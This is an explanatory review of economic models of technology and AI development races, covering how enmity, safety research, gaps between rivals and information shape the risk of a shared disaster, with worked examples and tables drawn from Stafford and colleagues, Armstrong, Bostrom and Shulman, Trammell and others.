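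Even a tiny risk of this kind would matter in an endless stalemate. If each period of waiting carried a 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of disaster within 1,000 periods would be 63%, and it would approach certainty as the stalemate continued. The racers in this model care equally about all future periods, so they would prefer the 5% risk of deploying the weakest version. Racers that cared mostly about the near future might still abstain.

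### What would make the final level safe

A final level is most likely to be safe when the danger comes mainly from ignorance. For example, physicists who feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere resolved that fear by finding out that the reaction could not sustain itself, without having to invent a safer bomb.

But research can also bring bad news. If the measurements had shown that the air would burn, more knowledge would have made the bomb unusable. In Stafford and colleagues' model, however, each new level of knowledge gives a racer a safer way to reach the same capability. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of news. It models a firm that scales up a technology that may turn out beneficial or harmful, under a regulator that wants the firm to proceed more carefully.

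The firm can learn in two ways. In "learning by waiting", it gains information as time passes, while the scale of the technology stays the same. In "learning by doing", it gains information by scaling the technology up, through development or deployment. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm cannot scale back down, which makes learning by doing dangerous. Discovering some facts may require both, as when a side effect appears only after a technology has been in large-scale use for long enough.

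In the three-level model, racers learn only by waiting. If some dangers appear only in use, a racer that waits will reach level 3 without having found them, so its first full deployment will be risky however long it waited. A racer could learn more from small deployments, but these might alarm the rival, and in the model each one would count as an attempt to win.

Geist and Lohn expected the risks of military AI to diminish after the "break-in period". This supports the assumption that δ falls at a given capability, but it is weaker support for the assumption that the final, most powerful version carries no risk.

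### Technologies that stay dangerous

Some technologies remain dangerous even after people understand them well. Stafford and colleagues mention times during the Cold War when an American or Soviet warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. Those risks came from the systems around the warheads and the little time leaders would have had to decide, rather than from any doubt about whether the warheads would work.

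The choice between safety and performance persisted too. A permissive action link prevents unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon by requiring a secret code to launch or detonate it, but commanders who need the code may be slower to respond, or unable to respond if they lose contact with their government. Keeping missiles on high alert poses a similar choice. A state with mature nuclear technology thus resembles a racer at a risky level 3, which still has to decide how close to the limit to operate.

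Stafford and colleagues describe several ways AI could lead to a shared disaster, and research would probably affect them differently. Better testing should make an intelligence system less likely to malfunction. It would do much less to stop someone from stealing a cyberweapon's code, and a better understood weapon might even be more useful to the thief. A system for finding a rival's nuclear launchers becomes more destabilizing as it gets more accurate.

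The last example suggests that the final level could be riskier than the ones below it. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a similar possibility in an extension of their model. In it, a harmful technology can become beneficial over time, for instance because researchers develop safeguards or governments adopt new rules, but this can take longer at a larger scale, where harms may be harder to mitigate.

Making the most powerful version riskier does not necessarily make the race more dangerous. In the example of the two racers at level 3, suppose full deployment carries a 25% risk of disaster instead of 15%, with everything else unchanged. A racer that switches from partial to full deployment for one period now expects to lose 0.262 + 0.141e. It gains from the switch only if e is above about 0.61, compared with 0.31 before. At e = 0.6, mutual partial deployment is now an equilibrium, so the lowest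 overall risk at level 3 falls from 18.75% to 6%. Full deployment by both also remains an equilibrium, and its overall risk rises to about 31%.

Holding back works because the racers have a safer version to fall back on. If more advanced knowledge makes every version more dangerous, for example because thieves want the knowledge itself, holding back offers much less protection. The technology would no longer fit Stafford and colleagues' rule that a racer that knows more can always match a given capability at lower risk.

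### Whether there is a final level at all

Level 3 is the last level in this model, but racers might keep finding something more powerful to build. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms can always move further ahead, and each capability stays dangerous until safety research catches up with it, even if both firms pause. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model of two competing firms, likewise ties the danger to the most advanced technology that either firm has reached, and it has no last level at which the danger must vanish.

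A similar disagreement exists about technological risk to humanity as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to expect this risk to fall eventually, which is that societies are willing to pay more for safety as they become richer. Risk would then rise at first and later decline, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects to an earlier model of this kind by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption drives the risk. Thorstad thinks technological growth plausibly drives the most worrying risks, in which case the model gives no strong reason to expect them to decline.

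Neither argument shows whether a particular technology has a safe final level. A single planner who grows richer can choose to spend more on safety, but a racer that does so may lose to one that doesn't. Even if a society would eventually pay to make a technology safe, its rivals may deploy it before then.

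## Why a safer technology can make the race more dangerous

People sometimes respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* describes the later evidence as mixed. It is especially strong for NASCAR drivers, but many studies in other fields found little or no effect.

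In a technology race, safety research can lower δ0, the risk of a full deployment, but this gives racers that were holding back more reason to deploy fully. Stafford and colleagues show that the increase in full deployments can add more risk than the research removes.

Suppose one racer is at level 2, the other is at level 1, and researchers cut δ0 from 22% to 16%. If we solve the model with the paper's other values (δ1 = 0.05, σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.05 and α = 0.25), the overall disaster risk falls from about 24% to 17% between bitter enemies (e = 0.6), but rises from about 4% to 17% between less hostile rivals (e = 0.3).

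The bitter enemies deployed fully both before and after the improvement, so they just got a safer technology. The less hostile pair held back before the improvement but not after it. This left both members of that pair worse off by their own standards, as the leader's expected loss rose from 0.10 to 0.18 and the laggard's from 0.27 to 0.41.

Risk compensation differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. A homeowner with generous fire insurance may be careless because the insurer pays. In the three-level model, safety research makes a disaster less likely for a given choice but doesn't shift the harm to anyone else, since each racer loses 1 in a disaster however safe the technology is. Stafford and colleagues take the distinction from Reynolds (2015), *A Critical Examination of the Climate Engineering Moral Hazard and Risk Compensation*,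 which concerns the fear that research on artificially cooling the planet would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Reynolds argued that this fear was no reason to restrict the research if the goal was to minimize climate risks.

### How the overall risk rises and falls

Stafford and colleagues plot the overall disaster risk against δ0 in two charts, one for each level of enmity. Each line has three segments, each with a different equilibrium. The table below lists each equilibrium as (leading, lagging, tied). The exact percentages come from solving the model.

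| Enmity | δ0 | Equilibrium | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% to 17.1% | (2, 1, 2) | rises from 5.3% to 18.3% |
| 0.3 | 17.1% to 21.0% | (1, 0, 2) | rises from 9.3% to 9.8% |
| 0.3 | above 21.0% | (0, 0, 1) | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 5% to 30.5% | (2, 1, 2) | rises from 5.3% to 32.7% |
| 0.6 | 30.5% to 33.7% | (1, 0, 2) | rises from 11.1% to 11.6% |
| 0.6 | above 33.7% | (1, 0, 1) | 8.1% |

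The paper gives the two drops at e = 0.3 as about 17% and 20%.

Within a segment, the racers' behavior stays the same, so a more dangerous technology cannot lower the overall risk. On the first segment, everyone deploys fully, and raising δ0 by one percentage point raises the overall risk by slightly more than a point. On the second, racers deploy fully only if the laggard catches up, so the same increase in δ0 raises the overall risk by only about 0.14 points. On the third, nobody deploys fully before someone reaches level 3, and δ0 makes no difference.

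Between segments, full deployment becomes dangerous enough that some racer gives it up, and the overall risk drops.

### How restraint breaks down

Safety research lowers δ0, so it moves racers through these segments in reverse order. At e = 0.3, restraint breaks down in two stages.

The first change starts when the racers are tied. While both deploy partially, each expects to lose 0.224. A racer that switches to full deployment for one period gets the first shot and expects to lose δ0 + 0.014, where the 0.014 covers cases in which its shot fails harmlessly. Switching therefore lowers its expected loss once δ0 falls below 0.21. Both racers have this incentive, so both deploy fully, and each then expects to lose about 0.34.

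That changes what the leader does before the laggard catches up. If both racers wait, the laggard has a 43% chance of catching up, so the leader's expected loss is 0.43 times its expected loss in a tie. When tied racers deploy partially, the leader's expected loss is 0.096 if it waits and 0.098 if it makes one partial attempt and then waits again, so it waits. When tied racers deploy fully, those losses rise to 0.145 and 0.122, so the leader starts to deploy partially. It does so because a tie is now worse for it, even though partial deployment has become no safer.

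The second change starts with the laggard. The leader now deploys at capability level 1, which the laggard can match, so the laggard has an even chance of shooting first if it deploys. At δ0 = 16%, the laggard's expected loss is 0.348 if it waits and 0.340 if it makes one attempt, so it deploys.

The laggard's deployment changes the leader's best choice. If the laggard had waited, the leader would have lost about 0.11 by deploying partially and 0.17 by switching to full deployment for a period. Once the laggard deploys, the leader loses 0.18 by always deploying fully and 0.27 by switching to partial deployment for a period. The leader therefore deploys fully, which guarantees it the first shot. The laggard deployed to reduce its expected loss by less than 0.01, but it now expects to lose 0.41.

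These thresholds apply to the lowest-risk equilibrium. At e = 0.3, everyone deploying fully remains an equilibrium until δ0 reaches about 19%. If δ0 is between 17% and 19%, rivals could therefore settle on either the safer or the more dangerous equilibrium.

### What Stafford and colleagues prove

Proposition 1 establishes the rise and fall for two racers tied at level 2. Let P̂₂,₂ be the lowest overall disaster risk among the equilibria in that state, and let δ̄0 be the highest δ0 that the model allows. If σ1 is in a middle range and δ1 is low enough, there is a threshold δ0* and a constant π, between 0 and 1, such that:

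- for δ1 < δ0 < δ0*, P̂₂,₂ strictly increases with δ0
- for δ0* ≤ δ0 < δ̄0, P̂₂,₂ = π, which is less than the limit of P̂₂,₂ as δ0 approaches δ0* from below.

As full deployment becomes more dangerous, the overall risk rises until that danger reaches a threshold, then drops and stays flat. In the example with e = 0.3, the threshold is 21%. The overall risk in the tie reaches about 22% just below the threshold, then drops to 8.7%, the risk when both racers deploy partially. With e = 0.6, the threshold is about 34%, and the risk drops from about 35% to the same 8.7%.

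The condition on σ1 keeps partial deployment relevant. If level-1 versions almost never ended the race, tied racers that gave up full deployment would wait, and the risk would drop to zero. If level-1 versions almost always ended it, the model's restrictions would keep δ0 so low that full deployment might always be worth the risk.

Stafford and colleagues prove this result only for the tie. They rely on numerical calculations over a wide range of parameters for the gap, which their charts show. They report that Proposition 1 also holds with more than two racers. The same rise and fall appears when the final level is risky, as in the earlier example of two racers at level 3.

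### Why hostile rivals benefit sooner

In Stafford and colleagues' results, more enmity never lowers the overall risk, but it makes safety research more likely to help. Bitter enemies keep deploying fully even when doing so is very dangerous, so making the technology safer does little to reduce their restraint. As enmity increases from 0.3 to 0.6, the highest overall risk rises from about 18% to 33%, and the δ0 at which it occurs rises from 17% to 31%. When δ0 is below that value, any further reduction in it reduces the overall risk.

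However, a large safety improvement does not always reduce risk more than the restraint it replaces. At e = 0.6, the most cautious equilibrium has an overall risk of 8.1%, and researchers who started there would have to lower δ0 below about 7.6% to make the race safer than it was. At e = 0.3, lowering δ0 alone would not be enough. The most cautious equilibrium has a risk of 3.7%, while full deployment by everyone has a risk of 5.3% even at the lowest δ0 the model allows. Researchers would also have to make partial deployment safer.

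### Whether the effect is likely to be this strong

Risk compensation does not require a rival. Trammell models a single AI laboratory that chooses a capability C, while outsiders do an amount S of safety work. In the simplest version, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is exp(−C/S). The laboratory values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, so a positive k means that it would rather live without the technology than suffer the catastrophe. It maximizes

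exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

which gives C = S − k when S is greater than k. The chance of survival is then exp(−1 + k/S), which falls as S rises if k is positive. With k = 1, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47%. Early aircraft show how this could happen. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes.

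This result holds only if the laboratory always has something more powerful to deploy. Once capability reaches a limit, more safety work can only help, as it did when flying became routine. In the three-level model, a racer's knowledge sets that limit, so a racer already deploying at the limit cannot respond to a safety improvement by deploying something more powerful.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also worked with Paolo Bova and Nicholas Emery-Xu on a related model in which companies choose how much safety to give up for performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition in this model can erase the benefit of a small safety improvement. The improvement can even increase overall risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. Trammell thinks people should sometimes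 expect greater risk-taking to outweigh a safety improvement, but that in most cases it probably offsets only part of the improvement. One reason is that people take time to adjust, and accidents are less likely until they do.

The three-level model produces sudden jumps partly because it gives racers so few choices. A racer has at most two versions to choose from before level 3, so a tiny change in δ0 can make it switch from the safer version to the most dangerous one. Racers with many versions to choose from might move up gradually, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

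The effect also depends on the kind of safety improvement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have more reason to race when exceeding the safe limit by a given amount becomes less likely to cause disaster. Faster safety research encourages restraint instead, because firms can then advance more quickly while staying within the limit.

Compensation also depends on how much restraint there is to begin with. One reader of Trammell's post objected that AI developers were not holding back much, so safety work would have little restraint to undo. Trammell largely agreed, but thought there was a good chance this would change. By September 2026, according to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of several American AI companies had publicly supported slowing the development of the most capable systems, but that is weaker evidence of restraint than a decision not to deploy.

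### When to share safety research

Stafford and colleagues advise researchers to consider sometimes withholding safety results until they can substantially reduce the risk of a powerful weapon. They worry that partial progress could persuade governments to field autonomous weapons that are still quite dangerous. They see a similar danger in proposals to automate parts of nuclear command, where a more reliable system might lead a state to hand over decisions it would otherwise have left to people. The advice applies mainly when rivals are holding back their most powerful weapons. If high enmity has already led rivals to deploy them, making those weapons safer reduces the shared risk.

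They also suggest working to make less powerful versions safer, so that states use those instead. Trammell likewise favors making a medium-capability system safer, but not the high-capability system that people are afraid to use.

In the three-level model, this means lowering δ1 rather than δ0. At e = 0.3 and δ0 = 20%, cutting δ1 from 5% to 4% lowers the overall risk in the gap from 9.7% to 6.5%, because tied racers switch from full to partial deployment. But at δ0 = 22%, the same cut raises the overall risk from 3.7% to 6.5%. Tied racers were already deploying partially, but the leader now does too, instead of waiting. Cutting δ1 to 2% would lower the overall risk to 3.2%, so even research on the less powerful version may have to lower δ1 a lot before it helps.

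It can also matter who receives the research. Modeling Cooperation lists improving only the leader's safety as a step that can reduce risk in the related model. The reader who replied to Trammell said that much technical safety work helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which is a reason to share it more widely. Agreement makes it less likely that one developer will underestimate the danger and press ahead while the others hold back.

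## What happens when the laggard catches up

A race might seem most dangerous when the rivals are level, since a little extra progress could then decide it. Some economic models support this intuition. In the main model of Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), competitors work harder as the gap between them narrows.

Stafford and colleagues find no such general rule for the risk of disaster. They compare the racers to runners near the finish. Runners who are neck and neck each have a good chance of winning honestly, so they are unlikely to take a shortcut if the judges might notice. A runner who is far behind gives up. But a runner who is only somewhat behind can still win, though only by taking the shortcut.

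### Two effects of catching up

When a laggard moves from level 1 to level 2, the risk of an attempt at capability level 1 falls from δ0 to δ1, so a laggard that was already deploying becomes less dangerous.

But a laggard that was waiting may start to deploy once it catches up. The former leader may also take more risks because it has lost its head start. Catching up then leads to deployment attempts that would not otherwise have happened.

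The earlier examples with e = 0.3 show how large the second effect can be. At δ0 = 22%, neither racer deploys in the gap, but both deploy partially in a tie. The overall disaster risk is 3.7% if the race starts with a gap and 8.7% if it starts with a tie. At δ0 = 20%, the leader deploys partially in the gap and the laggard waits, but both deploy fully in a tie. Catching up then raises the risk from 9.7% to 21%.

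### Proposition 2

Stafford and colleagues' second main result gives conditions under which each effect is the stronger one. It applies if δ1 is low enough, δ0 is in a middle range, and the rate of progress α is either low enough or high enough. As before, P̂ is the lowest overall disaster risk among the equilibria, with P̂₂,₁ for the gap and P̂₂,₂ for the tie. There is then a threshold τ (tau), between 2δ1 and 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1, such that:

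- if e(1 − σ1) > τ, then P̂₂,₁ > P̂₂,₂ > 0, so the gap is riskier
- if 2δ1 < e(1 − σ1) ≤ τ, then P̂₂,₂ > P̂₂,₁ > 0, so the tie is riskier
- if e(1 − σ1) ≤ 2δ1, then both are zero, so there is no risk.

The product e(1 − σ1) combines enmity with low-tech performance. When it is very low, everyone waits for the safe final level. In the middle range, tied racers deploy partially but a laggard waits. Above τ, the laggard also deploys, but can do so only at the limit of its knowledge.

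The condition on δ0 ensures that full deployment is safe enough that a sufficiently hostile laggard will try it, but dangerous enough that tied racers prefer partial deployment.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If δ1 is high enough, tied racers wait, so a tie carries no risk and a gap cannot be safer. If δ0 and δ1 are both low, everyone may deploy fully throughout the race, and a tie can still be slightly safer when enmity and low-tech performance are high. In the example with e = 0.3 and δ0 = 16%, everyone deploys fully, and the overall risk is 17.1% in the gap and 16.8% in the tie.

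Stafford and colleagues also calculated the risks for many other parameter values. A tie seems to be at least as safe as a gap when enmity and low-tech performance are high enough, as long as full deployment is not too much riskier than partial deployment and level-2 versions perform well enough.

### A laggard with a three per cent chance

Stafford and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a chart of enmity against low-tech performance. The chart uses δ0 = 0.11, δ1 = 0.01, σ2 = 0.75 and α = 0.01, so knowledge advances very slowly. It shows which state is safer but not by how much. The percentages below are not in the paper; they come from solving the model with σ1 = 0.86.

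| Version | Disaster | Harmless failure | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's only version (level 1, full) | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| Level 2, partial | 1% | 86% | 13% |
| Level 2, full | 11% | 75% | 14% |

A racer at level 2 has little reason to deploy fully, because doing so raises its chance of winning by one percentage point and its chance of disaster by ten. The laggard has no safer version to deploy instead.

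| Enmity | Leader in the gap | Laggard in the gap | Risk in the gap | Risk in the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.14 | waits | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 0.16 | waits | waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.16 to 0.79 | deploys partially | waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| above 0.79 | deploys partially | deploys fully | 41% | 6.8% |

At e = 0.9, the laggard deploys, and the overall risk is about 41%. If it caught up, the risk would fall to about 7%. At e = 0.7, the laggard waits, and catching up would barely change the risk, from 6.73% to 6.76%.

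The risk in the gap jumps because the laggard is much more likely than the leader to end the race with a disaster. Both deploy at capability level 1 and fail equally often, so each is equally likely to end the race. The chance that the attempt ending the race causes a disaster is 1 in 14 (about 7%) if the leader made it and 11 in 14 (about 79%) if the laggard did. The average is 43%, but the actual figure is slightly lower because someone may reach the safe final level first.

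At e = 0.7, only the leader deploys in the gap, while both racers deploy in the tie. The risk hardly changes because every attempt uses a version with the same odds. Two racers make almost twice as many attempts per period as one, so they are only slightly more likely to cause a disaster before someone reaches level 3.

For most of the middle range in this example, "tie riskier" means a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point. The difference is much larger in the examples with faster progress, where the leader waits in the gap or tied racers deploy fully. A laggard that deploys creates a very large danger in this example, but only when it thinks defeat is nearly as bad as disaster.

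### When a laggard deploys

Suppose knowledge advances so slowly that the race will end before anyone learns anything new, and the leader keeps deploying partially. A laggard may then have good reason to deploy even if it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win.

If the laggard waits, the leader will eventually end the race. Each of the leader's attempts causes a disaster with probability δ1 and wins with probability 1 − σ1 − δ1. Given that one of them ends the race, the laggard's expected loss is

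[δ1 + (1 − σ1 − δ1)e] / (1 − σ1)

If the laggard deploys as well, it has an even chance of being the racer that ends the race. When it is, it loses 1 after a disaster and 0 after a win, so its expected loss is δ0 / (1 − σ1). Deploying is therefore better if

δ1 + (1 − σ1 − δ1)e > δ0

With the values in the example, this becomes 0.01 + 0.13e > 0.11, so e must exceed about 0.77. At e = 0.9, the laggard expects to lose 0.91 if the leader ends the race and 0.79 if it ends the race itself. Its own attempt would usually end in disaster, but disaster is only slightly worse for it than the defeat it otherwise expects.

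The condition can also be written as e(1 − σ1) > δ0 − δ1(1 − e). When δ1 is small, the right side is close to δ0, so the laggard's decision depends almost entirely on e(1 − σ1), the same product as in Proposition 2. Higher enmity can make up for lower performance. If 1 − σ1 is 0.12 instead of 0.14, the laggard deploys only when e is above about 0.91.

Stafford and colleagues show that this substitution has limits, because a laggard waits if either its enmity is low enough or its technology is poor enough, regardless of the other. In their chart, the laggard never deploys if low-tech performance is below about 0.114.

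The rate of progress matters because waiting is more attractive to a laggard that has a better chance of catching up. At α = 0.01, a waiting laggard has only a 5% chance of catching up before the race ends, and it deploys if e is above 0.79. At α = 0.25, its chance is 31%, and it deploys only if e is above 0.94. At α = 0.9, the leader will probably reach level 3 in the next period, so the laggard's chance of catching up falls below 10% and the threshold falls to 0.82. This may be why Proposition 2 requires progress to be either slow or fast, since a laggard that waits will probably lose in both cases.

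Stafford and colleagues suggest that Russia's efforts to develop more tactical nuclear capabilities than other countries may be an example of such a gamble. More generally, they argue that states afraid of falling behind in technology are more willing to rely on weapons and strategies that could escalate a conflict.

### Why the leader deploys sooner

A leader whose rival is about to deploy has a new reason to deploy too, since winning would end the race before the laggard could cause a disaster. In the example with e = 0.9, if the leader waited while the laggard kept trying, the race would have a 70% chance of ending in disaster, compared with 41% if the leader also deployed. The leader's expected loss would be 0.90 instead of 0.51.

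Even a leader that did not mind losing would deploy in this situation. Each of its attempts carries a 1% risk of disaster but a 13% chance of stopping the laggard, whose own attempts carry an 11% risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the incentive for a preventive attack, in which a state strikes early because it expects a worse danger later.

The leader's response can also make things worse. In the earlier example with e = 0.3 and δ0 = 16%, the leader responded to the laggard by switching from partial to full deployment, so that it would always shoot first.

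A laggard with no real chance of winning creates none of this pressure. According to Stafford and colleagues, overall risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that it could hardly succeed even by cutting corners. As it gains ground, its capabilities make it dangerous before it knows enough to be careful, so outside help that only partly closes the gap may raise the risk.

### Larger gaps when the final level is risky

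In the baseline model, the race is effectively over once somebody reaches level 3, so only one size of gap can be compared with a tie. If the final level is risky, the race continues, and a competitor at level 3 can be two levels ahead, one level ahead or tied.

Stafford and colleagues report that when the laggard catches up, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie if enmity and low-tech performance are both high. If either is low, the large gap is the safest of the three. These conditions are similar to those in the baseline model.

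An invented extension of the previous example shows how this can happen. Keep the same values and add σ3 = 0.64 and δ2 = 0.002. As before, assume that an endless stalemate is bad enough that somebody will eventually deploy. Solving this version gives the following overall risks:

| Leader at level 3, rival at | e = 0.7 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (large gap) | 1.6% | 26% |
| Level 2 (small gap) | 4.9% | 4.9% |
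| Level 3 (tie) | 4.0% | 4.0% |

At e = 0.7, the distant laggard waits. The leader is in no hurry, so it deploys at capability level 1, two levels below its knowledge level, and each attempt carries only a 0.2% risk.

At e = 0.9, the distant laggard deploys its only version, with an 11% risk per attempt. The leader moves up to capability level 2, which is riskier for it but guarantees that it goes first. Here the leader's extra risk makes the race safer. If it had stayed at capability level 1, the overall risk would have been 39% instead of 26%.

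A laggard at level 2 behaves the same way at both levels of enmity. It deploys at capability level 1, like the reckless laggard, but it understands that version well enough to reduce the risk from 11% to 1%. Most of the benefit of catching up therefore comes from moving from level 1 to level 2. Catching up completely reduces the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

### Three racers

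Proposition 2 also holds with more than two racers, according to Stafford and colleagues. For three racers, they compare a race with one leader and two laggards, one with two leaders and one laggard, and a three-way tie. The race with one leader is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is relatively low, and the three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, the race with two leaders can be safest.

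A third racer also weakens the case for waiting in a tie. If all three wait for a safe final level, each has only a 1 in 3 chance of winning and expects to lose 2e/3 instead of e/2. The condition for making one partial attempt while the others wait becomes

e(1 − σ1) > 1.5δ1

instead of e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1. With δ1 = 0.05 and σ1 = 0.5, the level of enmity at which waiting breaks down falls from 0.20 to 0.15. Stafford and colleagues likewise suspect that adding racers would increase the risk, because each would have less hope of being first to a technology that is both safe and effective.

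Two laggards can also make each other reckless. Take the values from their chart again, with σ1 = 0.86, e = 0.7 and very slow progress, and suppose that all three racers deploy at capability level 1 in random order. A laggard expects to lose 0.79 if it ends the race itself and 0.72 if the leader does, so it waits if the other laggard also waits. But it expects to lose 0.94 if the other laggard ends the race, since that would probably mean a disaster. If the other laggard deploys, waiting therefore brings an average loss of 0.83, and deploying is better. So there can be one equilibrium in which both laggards wait and another in which both deploy, even though a single laggard with the same enmity would wait.

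### Gaps that close gradually

Real competitors rarely move from a clear gap to an exact tie in one step. Stafford and colleagues acknowledge that using discrete knowledge levels limits them to comparing these two cases. They don't think racers must be exactly tied to show restraint, and suggest that a laggard might become more cautious as the gap shrinks.

A model with a continuous gap gives a different result. Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, studies a contest where two rivals can each progress at a steady rate, make a risky move that may push them forward or set them back, or quit for good. Competing is costly, and the current leader may win the prize at any moment. If the risky move is on average no better than steady progress, a rival that is behind takes the risk, however small the gap, and returns to steady progress only when it has caught up.

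In this contest, though, the follower's gamble can set back only its own progress, so it has much less reason to hold back than a laggard in a deployment race, where a gamble could cause a shared disaster. Liu's result shows that a narrow gap need not make a follower cautious, but it doesn't rule out a follower growing gradually more cautious as it catches up when it could also harm itself and everyone else.

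The outcome also depends on which firm's technology creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which also has a continuous gap, only the more advanced firm's capability creates risk. A follower can therefore race without adding any danger, and in one equilibrium the leader pauses to let it catch up.

### How the size of the lead affects the outcome

Another simplification is that a racer's chance of winning with a given shot does not depend on how far ahead its rival is. A leader that deploys at a higher capability level gets the first shot, but its extra knowledge does not help it resist a weapon the laggard has deployed. In reality, a more advanced state might have better defences.

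The example is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose the leader's defences cut the laggard's chance of winning with one attempt from 3% to 1%, and the other 2% become harmless failures. At e = 0.9, the laggard would then expect to lose about 0.92 if it ended the race itself and 0.91 if the leader did, so it would wait. The overall risk would fall from 41% to about 7%.

A racer's estimate of its own chances could have the same effect. A laggard that overestimated its technology might gamble even when waiting is the better choice in the model.

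### When one side can give up

If a laggard could quit the race, Stafford and colleagues would expect the most corner-cutting just before it did. They think such a race would resemble the one in Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), where two firms keep competing to innovate. Hörner found that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. Firms invest when they are far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, and when they are behind and want to stop their rival from getting too far ahead.

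Liu's model has a similar pattern. The follower keeps making the risky move until it is so far behind that it quits. If that move is somewhat better on average than steady progress, but not good enough to be worthwhile without a rival, the leader also makes it when the follower is close to quitting, to drive the follower out. A larger prize or a lower cost of competing makes the follower stay in longer.

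Liu's follower would quit almost as soon as it fell behind if it could not gamble. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly concludes that a firm trailing in a patent race will not compete unless it has some hope of jumping ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

These models cover effort and risks to a racer's own progress rather than shared disasters. But like Stafford and colleagues' work, they suggest that being behind can encourage risk-taking, and participants who fell behind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option. In a race with a shared disaster, the possibility that the laggard might quit would give the leader a further incentive to take risks. A laggard that quit could no longer cause a disaster, so the leader would gain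 both the prize and some safety by driving it out, and might accept a dangerous deployment to do so.

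## How the answer depends on what rivals know

To decide whether to gamble, a laggard needs to know who is ahead, and so does a leader deciding whether to drive the laggard out. Both racers know this in the three-level model, but a real racer may have to choose a level of risk without knowing whether its rival is far away or just behind.

Several models of this problem leave out time, so racers can't wait for a safer version. Each racer chooses once how much safety to give up, then one of them wins, and a disaster may follow.

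### One choice of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that later work extends. In this model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ (mu), and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, and that AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this probability, because the losers never build an AI.

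Armstrong and colleagues call c "capability", but it is closer to the three-level model's knowledge level than to its capability level, because a team cannot choose it. Enmity, e, has the same meaning as before. The maximum μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety. If μ is 5, some leads are too large to close by cutting corners.

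Suppose all abilities are public, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). To match the leader's score, the second team must accept a safety level that is lower by Δ. If it wins that way, its AI succeeds with probability s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), on a scale where its own success is worth 1 and a disaster 0. It therefore competes if

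s − Δ > s(1 − e), or es > Δ

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to compete. If Δ is its lead over that team, this level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. With a lead of 0.1, the risk is 80%, and if the top two teams are level, disaster is certain.

If each team knows only its own ability, a weak team takes more risk than a strong one. A team with ability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. If teams don't even know their own ability, they all choose the same level, μ/(en), also capped at 1.

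Averaging over all possible abilities gives the disaster risk before anyone knows how the teams compare:

- **No information:** 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en
- **Private information:** 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ < en − e + 1
- **Public information:** 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)], if μ < e

Above those limits on μ, the risk without information is zero. With private or public information, other formulas apply, and some risk always remains, because all the teams may turn out to be weak or the best two may be close together. The full formulas give these risks at μ = 1.5:

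| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. But more teams lower the risk when information is private and ability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. For example, when the importance of ability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

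Armstrong and colleagues call the effect of information an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from knowing something true. The effect is strongest when teams learn their own ability, but no government can easily choose not to know that. In 2013, they argued that AI researchers were nearly ignorant of their own ability, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build. Choosing between private and public information is more practical, but the model gives no general answer about which is better.

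### When a small lead is not enough

In this model the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, state 1 wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m measures the race's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, each side has a 50% chance whatever its score. A lead of 0.1 in the score gives a 55% chance of winning at m = 2 and 73% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' version.

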